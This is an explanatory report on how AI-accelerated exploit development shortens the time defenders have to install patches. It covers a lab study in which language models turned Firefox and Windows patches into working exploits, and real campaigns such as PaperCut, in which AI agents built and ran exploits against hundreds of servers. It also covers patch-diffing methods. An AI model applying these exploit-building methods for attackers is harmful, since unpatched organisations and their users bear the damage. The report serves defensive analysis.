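# Software patching and AI-accelerated attacks: can defence keep pace?

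## What a patch is and why its timing matters

A patch is a change to a piece of software that fixes a flaw. Security flaws, called vulnerabilities, let someone do what the software should forbid, such as read another user's files or run programs on a stranger's computer. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Widely used software almost always contains undiscovered flaws, so its makers keep issuing patches for as long as they support it, and the people who run it have to keep installing them.

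A patch protects a computer only once that computer runs the corrected code. Until then, the patch's release may help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed and work out the mistake. This technique, called patch diffing, used to take specialists weeks. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic had a language model do it and got working exploits within hours. Installing patches was long a chore for IT departments, and results like this one have made it urgent to install them quickly.

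Microsoft released fixes for 1,093 flaws on 10 November 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026); a year earlier the company had averaged around 100 a month. Attackers were already using one of the 1,093, a flaw in the Outlook mail program. A flaw that attackers can use before its maintainer has a patch is called a zero-day, because defenders have had no days to respond. When Microsoft published the fix, the Outlook flaw became an n-day, a flaw disclosed or patched some number of days (n) ago that attackers can still use on any machine without the patch. The time between a patch's release and its installation on a given machine is the patch gap.

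Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But they counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and they think n-days account for most of the growth. Zero-days also rose, from about 8 a month to 11. These are counts of flaws, not of victims, and a single n-day in Windows can do more damage than many zero-days aimed at one target each.

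### From discovery to installation

Before a flaw stops being dangerous on a given computer, someone has to find it, report it, fix it, release the fix and install it. Often a different party does each step.

Software makers' own engineers, outside researchers, criminals and intelligence agencies all find flaws, and they increasingly use AI agents to do it. Attackers keep quiet about what they find, while researchers mostly report it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, sends a detailed technical description to the company or open-source project responsible for the fix. By default it tells nobody else, not even other organisations that the flaw affects, because wider sharing had led to leaks and slower patches (Google Project Zero, 2019). Each report carries a deadline, after which the team publishes the details. Its researchers had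 earlier let vendors set the timing for more than a decade, during which many fixes took over six months and some never came.

A flaw that becomes public normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier from a shared list, so that people discussing it know they mean the same flaw. One patch can fix several flaws. AusCERT's *ESB 2017.0661* (2017), an Australian security bulletin, lists six CVEs for a single Windows patch. The list is incomplete because cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE, but it has still grown sharply. The security firm VulnCheck's count for 2026 has passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

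The maintainer, the company or volunteer project that looks after the code, then decides how much the report matters. *Inside the MSRC* (2018), a post from Microsoft's security response centre, describes a scale that runs from critical through important, moderate and low to "defense in depth". Fixes for critical and important flaws go into the next monthly updates, and fixes for lesser ones usually wait for the next version of the product. Someone writes the change and checks that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, but Google Project Zero recalls several occasions when a first patch was incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability.

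Releasing a patch makes the fix available to users and attackers at the same time. Microsoft posts corrected files in a public catalogue on the second Tuesday of each month, with a short advisory for each flaw. It releases fixes for the most critical flaws, and for those already under attack, without waiting for that date. In open-source projects, the fix may appear in the public code well before anyone ships a product that contains it. Project Zero regards this as usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw, even if the change isn't labelled as a security fix.

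Whoever runs a machine is responsible for installing its patches. Home computers mostly install them automatically, though they may need a restart. Administrators in organisations tend to try a patch on a few less important machines first. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) still recommends this, because a badly tested update can itself take down production systems. Online services are easier to patch because the operator corrects the software on its own servers and customers need do nothing. For this reason, Microsoft leaves such fixes out of its monthly cycle.

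### Why no single channel reaches every machine

Some software is so common that a serious flaw in it concerns nearly everyone who owns a computer or a phone. A universal patch is one that must reach nearly every copy of such software. Even a company the size of Microsoft or Google cannot update all the copies through a single system.

Much of the trouble comes from code that many products share. In the same week as Microsoft's November release, Google patched a zero-day in Chrome. Microsoft's Edge and several other browsers are built on the same open-source project, Chromium, so their makers each had to ship the fix to their own users. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the time between a fix in the original (upstream) project and its release by the downstream makers who build on it. During that time, even users who install every update on the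 day it arrives are exposed, because the fix has not been released for their product.

Even one company may deliver patches through several channels. The fix for the Outlook zero-day came through the Office updates, not the Windows update released the same day, and @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意。右クリックメニュー刷新や「クラウド再構築」など新機能を盛り込んだWindows 11「KB5132061」詳細* (2026) told readers to watch for the difference. Someone who had let Windows update itself could reasonably, but wrongly, have believed the flaw was fixed. Some machines cannot get ordinary updates, either because they cannot run a version that the maker still supports or because their owners have no right or means to change the software inside them.

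### Why monthly releases made sense

Until 2003, Microsoft shipped each patch when it was ready. It acknowledged in *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023) that these sporadic updates made it hard for IT staff to deploy critical patches in time. Better timing was the "number one customer request", according to Microsoft's *10 years of update tuesdays* (2013), and in October 2003 the company moved to monthly releases. Other vendors followed. A year after Microsoft's change, Fisher reported in *Changing Patch Habits With Microsoft* (2004) that administrators said predictable release dates had let them plan testing and deployment.

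Batching made sense because testing and restarting thousands of machines costs money and interrupts work, and doing it once a month is far cheaper than doing it at a dozen unpredictable times. The drawback is that a finished fix may wait some weeks for release. The delay does users little harm if nobody else knows of the flaw, because attackers can't compare the patched and unpatched code until Microsoft releases the fix. Another week or two of testing after the release is also tolerable, provided attackers need longer than that to build an exploit.

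So the schedule assumed that other people would seldom find the same flaw while its fix waited, and that turning a patch into an attack was slow. Xiao and colleagues describe the second assumption as the belief that this work takes "expert-weeks" and that few experts can do it. That was fairly accurate for a long time. Monthly patching was reasonable given what it replaced and how slowly attackers used to work.

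### WannaCry, or how to lose a race with a two-month lead

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch, *MS17-010* (2017), for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. On 12 May, 59 days later, a program called WannaCry began to spread through machines without the patch. WannaCry was ransomware, which locked a computer's files and demanded payment for their return. The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Microsoft's *WannaCry ransomware attack* (2017), from June, gave a higher count of over 300,000 computers in more than 150 countries.

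The watchdog examined the attack's effect on the National Health Service (NHS) in England, where it disrupted at least 80 of 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Five hospitals had to divert emergency ambulances. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. The disruption could have been worse, but that evening a security researcher found and activated a switch in the program that stopped it from locking more devices.

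Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March. NHS Digital, the central IT body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the patch. The trusts concerned therefore had time to protect these devices before the attack, but did not install it. No national body had a formal way to check whether trusts had complied, and NHS Digital could not force them to.

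Other machines could not have been patched in time. About 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches, and it released one for this flaw only after the attack. Some MRI scanners had XP built in, and only their vendors, whose support was often poor, could update them. Trusts could still have isolated such machines from the network, though this would have been less convenient. According to the National Audit Office, properly managed firewalls would have protected organisations whether or not they had patched.

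The watchdog found no clear relationship between infection and the official ratings of a trust's leadership, which suggests that bad management was not the whole explanation. Infected trusts tended to be large, and some trusts told the investigators that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to look after. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) called security a responsibility that companies and customers share, but acknowledged that updates can be "a formidable practical challenge for many customers".

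The episode shows that many machines can remain vulnerable two months after a fix exists, even with official warnings and a supported operating system. The 59 days do not measure how long it took to turn the patch into an exploit, because the exploit came from a collection stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

### How exposure depends on two speeds

A simple model helps to see what changes when attackers get faster. Call a machine exposed while it is unpatched and a working exploit exists. Suppose that the share of unpatched machines halves every *h* days after a patch's release, and that the exploit appears *A* days after the release. Then the average exposure per machine, in days, is

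(*h* / ln 2) × 2^(−*A*/*h*)

The factor 2^(−*A*/*h*) is the share of machines still unpatched when the exploit arrives. The factor *h*/ln 2, about 1.44 times *h*, is how much longer those machines stay unpatched on average. Machines patched before day *A* add nothing because they were never exposed.

If *h* is 20 days and the exploit appears 30 days after release, about 35% of machines are still unpatched when it appears. They stay exposed for another 29 days on average, so the average exposure across all machines is about 10 days. If the exploit appears on the day of release (*A* = 0), every machine is exposed from the start and the average rises to about 29 days. Exposure nearly triples even though patching is no slower. To bring the average back to 10 days with *A* = 0, *h* must fall to about 7 days.

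The model also implies that faster patching still helps, but reduces exposure by a smaller proportion than it once did. In the old conditions, with *A* = 30, an organisation that halved *h* from 20 days to 10 would cut its exposure from about 10 days to less than 2, because most of its machines would be patched before the exploit arrived. With *A* = 0, the same change cuts exposure by only about half, from 29 days to 14.

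This example is only an illustration, and its 20-day figure is assumed rather than measured. In practice, the number of unpatched machines does not halve at regular intervals. Machines that update themselves are patched quickly, while others may stay unpatched for years, or forever if no patch exists for them. The model also assumes that all machines are equally attractive targets, that firewalls and other protections have no effect, and that every attacker has an exploit as soon as it exists. It counts days of danger rather than break-ins. The choice of *A* = 0 is easier to defend, since Project Zero now treats it as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

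For a zero-day, even *A* = 0 understates the exposure. If attackers have an exploit *B* days before the patch comes out, every machine is exposed for those *B* days, however diligent its owner, and the average exposure becomes *B* + *h*/ln 2. With *h* = 20 and a two-week head start for the attacker, that is about 43 days. The time a maintainer spends writing and releasing the fix then counts in full, as does any time the fix waits for the second Tuesday of the month. The NSA had an exploit for the WannaCry flaw before Microsoft released the patch on 14 March 2017, so exposure to at least one very capable attacker began before that date.

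## How quickly a published fix becomes a working attack

In the exposure model, *A* is the number of days from a patch's release to the first exploit. Exploits used to take weeks. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, looked at 25 n-days in 2020 and found that 16 had taken attackers a month or more to exploit, according to Xiao and colleagues. Most figures from 2026 are in hours, and one widely quoted average is below zero, though these figures don't all measure the same thing.

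### What a patch gives away

Security patches tend to be small. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space meant for 64 characters without checking the name's length. The patch adds a check that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the new check and infer that the old version writes the extra characters over whatever comes next in memory. Finding that mistake from scratch might have meant reading hundreds of thousands of lines of code, but this comparison, called patch diffing, narrows the search to the few lines that changed.

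An attacker who knows where the mistake is must still build an input that reaches the faulty code and makes it misbehave, often by crashing. Researchers call this a proof of concept. Getting from a crash to control is usually harder, because the program has to fail in a way that makes it run the attacker's instructions instead of stopping, and modern systems have protections designed to prevent this. A common one, address space layout randomisation (ASLR), moves code and data to different places in memory each time a program runs, so that an attacker cannot know in advance where they will be.

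Few people could turn a patch into a working attack, and even fewer could when the maker kept the source code private. The attacker then has only the compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without most of the names and structure that make source code readable, and must work out what it does. Academics had automatically generated exploits from a few patches as early as 2008, but for most flaws an attacker still needed a skilled reverse engineer with enough time.

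### Anthropic's test on 39 patches

Xiao and colleagues tested how much of that engineer's work a language model could do. They took 18 patches for SpiderMonkey, the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript in web pages, and 21 for the kernel, or core, of Windows. The Windows patches were harder because Windows's source code is not public, while Firefox's is.

For Firefox, each model worked in an isolated Linux system with a command line and a text editor but no internet access. It received the lines of code that the patch changed, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after the fix. Xiao and colleagues withheld the original bug report and removed the maintainers' own test for the flaw. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old copy but not the new one, which showed that the model had found the patched flaw.

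Six models had three attempts at each of the 18 patches. Claude Opus 4.5 crashed SpiderMonkey for 2 patches, the later Opus 4.8 for 11, and Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, for 14. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and its thirteenth within 40, but the fourteenth took about three hours. The three best models were also given 50 attempts at each patch. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven patches, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 on one each.

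Then the models had to turn their crashes into exploits. To pass, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code cannot open and, as before, work only on the old copy. Mythos Preview wrote eight, the first in just under an hour and all of them within about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other two models wrote none.

The Windows test gave each model what an attacker could get on the day of the patch: the old and new program files, Microsoft's advisory, the public list of function names, and the output of standard tools that reconstruct code and list the functions that changed. The model could try out its attacks on a running copy of Windows Server 2025, where it started with an ordinary user's rights and succeeded if it gained full control of the machine. The graders reran each attempt on a fresh copy of Windows, and another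 language model checked for cheating. All 21 flaws were newer than every model's training data, so no model could have memorised a published exploit.

| | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Even Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 crashed Windows for 13 of the 21 patches, but only Mythos Preview took control of it. Opus 4.8 built several of the components an exploit needs but never joined them together. Getting from a crash to control is the step that used to separate experts from everyone else, and it also costs more. Mythos Preview's 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in usage fees, or about $120 each, while its eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each.

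### How far the results reach

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, but their results support a narrower claim. Mythos Preview failed to write an exploit for 13 of the 21 Windows patches and 10 of the 18 Firefox ones. Each flaw was timed separately and only the fastest of three attempts counted, so "eight exploits in 12 hours" describes someone who works on every patch at once. Specialists also built the test environment, although they kept it simple. Still, an attacker may need only one working exploit for a common system.

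They also say that Mythos Preview had its first Firefox exploit "within an hour of Mozilla issuing the patch", 18 days before users could get the corrected browser. This timing is a reconstruction, because the experiment used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. Someone watching Mozilla's code on the day would first have had to work out which of the many changes fixed a security flaw, but the models received only security fixes, each with a severity rating.

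They also compared their results with Microsoft's forecasts. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those. The crashes are weak evidence against the ratings, which are meant to predict exploitation rather than crashes. Better evidence is that the model gained full control through one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

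Neither set of exploits amounts to a complete attack. The eight Firefox exploits worked against SpiderMonkey, the browser's JavaScript engine, running on its own. Real attacks on browsers usually chain several exploits, most commonly starting with the JavaScript engine, so these eight are only a first step. The Windows exploits lack that first step, because they work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. In both cases the models did not have to find targets, deliver anything to them or avoid detection.

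Anthropic also switched off the safeguards on its public models for the test, so the results measure what the models can do, not what a customer could have got them to do. Anthropic built the models, the test and the graders, and it sells access to its models, so it matters whether anyone outside the company has seen the same speed.

### Fifty-one minutes, with some help

On 20 May 2026 the makers of Drupal, a system for running websites, released a fix for a serious flaw. They had announced the release more than 48 hours in advance so that administrators could set aside time to install it. Miggo (2026), a security company, had asked Claude to watch for the release. It reports having a working exploit 51 minutes after Claude detected the patch, at a cost of less than $10.

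The announcement made the job easier because Claude knew when and where to look. The same change appeared in all six updated versions of Drupal and was 47 lines long, spread across three files. Claude's first five attempts at an exploit failed, and a researcher had to help it get past a syntax problem. The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Advisories Highlight Need for AI Code Governance* (2026) also points out that the test did not involve breaking into a real site.

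The type of flaw also matters. This was an SQL injection, which lets a visitor insert database commands into an ordinary web request. Exploiting one doesn't require defeating the protections around a program's memory, so it largely avoids the stage at which most of the models in Anthropic's test failed. We can therefore infer little from the 51 minutes about how long a Windows kernel flaw would take. Miggo also claims in its timeline that its exploit could run code on the server, but the demonstration it describes ends with an administrator's password being scrambled. The company sells a product that blocks attacks on unpatched applications and argues that patching first is failing as a strategy, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a short time.

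Other evidence does suggest that attackers moved fast. Tenable (2026) notes that people were sharing the changed lines on social media within hours, and that on the same day someone published a proof of concept for detecting the flaw. Two days after the release, Drupal's makers updated their advisory to say that attempts to exploit the flaw had begun, according to Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-9082* (2026).

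Attackers sometimes acted within hours even before any of the experiments described here. Moses, on Amazon's security blog, reports that groups linked to China were trying to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in the React web software, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. *A* was already close to zero for an easy flaw in open-source code, and the Windows results suggest it may be falling towards zero for difficult flaws in closed software too.

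### Four hours of work, four days after the patch

The PaperCut campaign is stronger evidence than any of these tests because it had real victims and two security companies examined the attacker's records. PaperCut makes software that organisations use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 it released emergency patches for two flaws that, used together, let an outsider run code on a PaperCut server. GreyNoise (2026), a company that studies attacks by running decoy systems, had been following one attacker's server since July and reconstructed what happened there.

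At 14:44 UTC on 31 August the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, set up a workspace and downloaded PaperCut's advisory along with patched and unpatched versions of the software. About 70 minutes later, AI agents were comparing the two versions and developing exploits. They tested these on servers in Africa and then in a small lab network they had built. By 18:39, just under four hours after the workspace was set up, they were running code on a victim's server in Australia. A little over two hours later, they had administrator rights across the victim's network.

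The attacker launched the full campaign the next morning and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the end of 2 September, the attacker had broken into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half the servers were in education. The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for directing coding agents, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so any safeguards in OpenAI's own models did not apply.

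The work did take under four hours, but the attacker started it almost four days after the patch was released, so defenders had about four days to patch before the first break-in. An organisation that patched within three days would have escaped this campaign. It might still have been breached by someone else, since others were already exploiting the flaws when PaperCut released its patches, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026).

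Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026) gives a second account, based on files the attacker left exposed on the same server. It plays down the novelty of the exploit and emphasises the labour the agents saved. The agents kept notes on what they had tried, rewrote their tools after failures and sorted the failures by cause. One summary divides 291 unsuccessful targets into groups such as timeouts and refused configuration changes, so that the next round could deal with each problem separately. The tools could process 200 targets at once and retry failures up to 100 times, whereas a person working by hand would probably have given up on most of the failed targets.

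The case has limits as evidence. The attacker also searched for exploits that others had published, so the four hours may include some of their work, and nobody can say how long the same person would have needed without AI. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain administrator rights over the whole network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker had not yet followed up on the others. A filter run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked the attack on at least one target.

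Other attackers have used AI for less demanding work. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek agent to look for targets and collect exploit tools, but the confirmed damage came from exploits the attacker ran by hand. SecurityWeek reports that Google caught the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of prompts to analyse disclosed flaws and check that exploits for them worked. Such work may do little to shorten the time to a first exploit, but it lets a group keep exploits for many more n-days ready.

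### PHP2Shell: millions of attempts, few break-ins

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. At 14:00 UTC on 21 October 2026, its maintainers released a patch for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a web server. Moses reports that one of Amazon's decoy systems had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days earlier, when only the people preparing the fix were supposed to know about them. The attempt came through an anonymising network, which suggests an attacker rather than a researcher, but Amazon does not know how that person learned of the flaws.

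Details of the flaws then leaked before the official release, as Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) recounts. On 20 October the flaws' CVE identifiers began to circulate online, and that evening Calif, the security firm that had reported them, accidentally published a video of its exploit working. Fastly, which filters web traffic for its customers, saw the first tool named after the flaws at 03:59 the next morning. At 07:41 another firm, Chainguard, released software containing the fix more than six hours early. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026), the PHP Foundation acknowledged that from then on attackers could analyse the patch before most users could install it. Attackers can therefore start patch diffing as soon as the first copy of a fix is available, even if that is before the official release date.

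Cloudflare's chief executive said his company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and eventually millions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). But any request that looks like an attack counts as an attempt. Fastly stored roughly 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and senders had labelled about a third of them as defensive checks. Amazon could not tell whether the early exploits that reached its decoys would have worked on real systems.

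Many of the exploits probably would not have worked. Running code reliably through these flaws requires bypassing ASLR remotely, and most of the public exploits failed to do so, according to a researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). The first confirmed break-ins came from a campaign that began on 23 October, two days after the patch. The security company Dream counted 25 servers compromised in that campaign, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). About three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed cases, mostly involving firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. More may emerge, because victims often discover a break-in weeks or months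 later.

The PHP Foundation's director said there was no reported exploitation before the fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). This seems to contradict Amazon, but both can be right if the director meant successful attacks and Amazon meant attempts. The time to exploit is minus four days if the first attempt counts, but at least plus two days if only a confirmed break-in does.

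### How an average can be minus seven days

The statistic that people quote most often on this subject comes from M-Trends, Mandiant's annual report. The mean time to exploit fell to "an estimated -7 days" in 2025, writes Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*. In 2018 it had been 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. (The 22 seconds have nothing to do with patches. They are the median time that one criminal group takes to pass its access to a victim's network on to another.)

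The average can be negative because each exploited flaw's time to exploit runs from the patch to the first known attack, so an attack 30 days before the patch counts as −30. A mean of −7 days is not enough to show that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released", as Kutscher concludes, though that may be true. If attackers first exploited eight of ten flaws 10 days after their patches and the other two 75 days before, the mean would be (8 × 10 − 2 × 75) / 10 = −7 days, even though the patch came first for most of the flaws and the median was +10 days.

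Some attacks come very early. A timestamp that rfxn (2026) recovered from a compromised server suggests that attackers were exploiting a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, about four months before its public disclosure in April 2026. If the timestamp is genuine, averaging that flaw with twelve others that attackers first used 10 days after the patch would give a time to exploitation of about zero days.

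Time to exploit also records only the first attacker, so fast patching can still prevent attacks when the figure is negative. Help Net Security describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server that at least two groups exploited before there was a patch and three more exploited afterwards. Prompt patching would have stopped those last three. Attacks on PaperCut had also begun by the time of the patch, but all 440 compromises that GreyNoise counted came later.

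More seriously, the average leaves out flaws that nobody attacks, because they have no time-to-exploit. At the rate Google's researchers reported for 2026, only two or three of every 1,000 disclosed flaws would count towards the mean. An administrator with 1,000 patches to install therefore can't conclude that attackers are a week ahead on all of them.

This can even make the average improve while the danger grows. If AI let attackers exploit 90 more flaws on top of the ten in the example, each one day after its patch, there would be ten times as many exploited flaws, but the mean would rise from −7 days to +0.2. Anyone watching only the mean would think that defenders had gained a week. If the growth in exploited flaws keeps coming mainly from n-days, a future edition of M-Trends could well report a higher average even though the year was more dangerous.

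Rapid7's figures for the same year are quite different. Its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a mean of 28.5 days for 2025, down from 61, and a median of 5 days, down from 8.5. Rapid7 counts the days until a flaw enters the KEV catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. CISA can only list a flaw after learning of an attack, so this date will usually be later than the first attack, sometimes much later. A few slow cases also raise Rapid7's mean far above its median.

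Rapid7 also says that attackers exploited 0.8% of disclosures in 2025, more than three times Google's share for 2026, but Rapid7 was presumably dividing by severe flaws only. It counts 146 exploited flaws, all in the upper part of the severity scale, and 146 is 0.8% of about 18,000, far fewer than all the flaws disclosed that year. If so, the two percentages don't conflict, but they can't be compared to show a trend either.

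The figure of minus seven days also does not measure the effect of AI. Mandiant bases the metrics in M-Trends on its investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, and Kutscher writes that the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". He links the fall to zero-days, especially those that spies use against routers and similar equipment. The figure reflects attacks by people who knew of a flaw before its maker had fixed it, whereas Anthropic's experiment and the PaperCut campaign concern attackers who learned from the fix.

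To decide how quickly to patch, an administrator would need to know what share of all patched flaws attackers are exploiting a day, a week and a month after the patch is released. Unlike the mean, this share would include flaws that aren't attacked in the count, and it would rise if AI made more n-days worth exploiting.

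## Whether fixes can be written as fast as flaws are found

With a zero-day, users are exposed for the whole time a maintainer takes to write the fix. AI has made flaws much easier to find, for attackers as well as researchers. It has done less to speed up the work that follows a report, and volunteers do much of that work in open-source projects.

### What 45 reports cost one project

curl is an open-source program for transferring data over the internet. Thousands of Windows applications and all of Apple's operating systems contain its code. In late October 2026 its maintainers enrolled it in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to search open-source projects for flaws. Early on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs, writes curl's lead developer, Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

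A maintainer first has to reproduce the problem by triggering it on a real copy of the program. AI has made this easier, and all 45 reports came with something that was supposed to trigger the flaw. The reports took longer to read, though, because they were very long even when the problem was simple.

The next step is to check whether somebody already knows about the flaw. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists 18 flaws in Anthropic's public records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A language model can tell that two reports describe the same mistake, but only if it can see both, and finders usually keep unfixed flaws secret from one another.

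The maintainer then has to judge whether the bug is a security flaw and, if so, how serious it is. Stenberg's team confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were bugs with no significant security consequence, three were not bugs, and following the advice in the last one would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The count of vulnerabilities is low partly because the team had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. But severity also depends on how people use a program, and AI still judges it poorly. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

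Many of the curl reports included a suggested patch. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out and write the fix. When Stenberg published his account, 11 of the 41 real problems were still open.

A finished fix needs testing, which computers mostly do unattended once someone has written the tests. It may also need porting to older versions that people still use, where the surrounding code can differ too much for the same change to work. AI can adapt the change, but someone has to check the result for each version.

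Finally, somebody has to decide to publish a release. In February, Joe (2026) pointed out on a public security mailing list that a fix for Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, was already in the project's public code but not in any release, the latest of which was five months old. Maintainers can publish sooner when they have a reason. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl's team brought its October release forward after learning of one serious flaw, and that fixes for 21 lesser flaws went out early with it.

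### The counts from Project Glasswing

The largest public record of AI-found flaws comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let selected defenders use Mythos Preview before the public could. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The May figures below come from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the running totals on the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

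| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic calls the second row "disclosed", which, as Coopersmith notes, means that it told the maintainers privately, not the public.

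By November, most candidates had not reached a maintainer. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Maintainers had received only 1,862 findings after such a review, and another 3,225 without one. More than 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed outside Anthropic nor sent to a maintainer. On 8 October, Anthropic had put the totals at just over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 manual reviews, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In under four weeks, the list grew by nearly 9,000 while the firms reviewed a few hundred more.

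Anthropic's OSS Scanner is meant to ease this bottleneck by having projects agree to check the findings themselves when they enrol, but this mostly moves the work from paid reviewers to maintainers. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, and many described the same flaws as its other reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed the duplicates from its totals in November, which is why the number of direct reports is now so much lower.

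VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a much harsher reading of the same data. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, divides the 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings by all 37,966 candidates to get a fix rate of about 0.6%. That rate doesn't measure how quickly maintainers work, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. A fairer complaint is that the dashboard reports 629 fixes, far more than the ledger. Anthropic withholds the names of affected projects until their disclosure periods end, but the ledger should show a finding's status before then, so secrecy doesn't obviously explain the difference.

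VulnCheck also doubts the 94% confirmation rate, partly because curl's maintainers rejected so many reports. But the two results are closer than they look, because Anthropic's figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the project never promised to protect against that kind of misuse. At curl, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem of some kind. So Claude is good at finding bugs, but a confirmed finding may be much less dangerous than the word "vulnerability" suggests.

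### How fixes can take two weeks while most flaws stay open

In May, Anthropic wrote that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Yet maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws Anthropic had reported. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

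The two figures are compatible, because an average time to patch includes only patched flaws. Suppose a project receives 100 reports on the same day, fixes 12 in an average of two weeks, and never gets to the other 88. Six months later, its average time to patch is still two weeks, though it has patched only 12% of the reported flaws.

Two weeks does not seem to be the typical patching time across all the reports. Between 22 May and 2 November, a period of 164 days, the number of reports rose by 3,491, or about 21 a day. If each took two weeks to patch, only the last fortnight's reports, about 300 at that rate, would still be open, but 4,458 had no known patch.

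Anthropic gave three reasons for the low share in May. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally had 90 days before publication. Some projects had released fixes without an advisory, so Anthropic might not have noticed them. The maintainers were also overloaded.

The first reason is weaker now, because every report sent by 22 May was more than five months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 known patches had been for those 1,596 reports, fewer than 40% of the reports would have led to a patch. Some of the 629 were surely for later reports, so the true share must be lower unless Anthropic has missed many fixes.

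### How a backlog grows

If *r* reports arrive each month and maintainers fix *f* of them, a backlog that starts at *B*₀ will after *t* months be

*B*₀ + (*r* − *f*) × *t*

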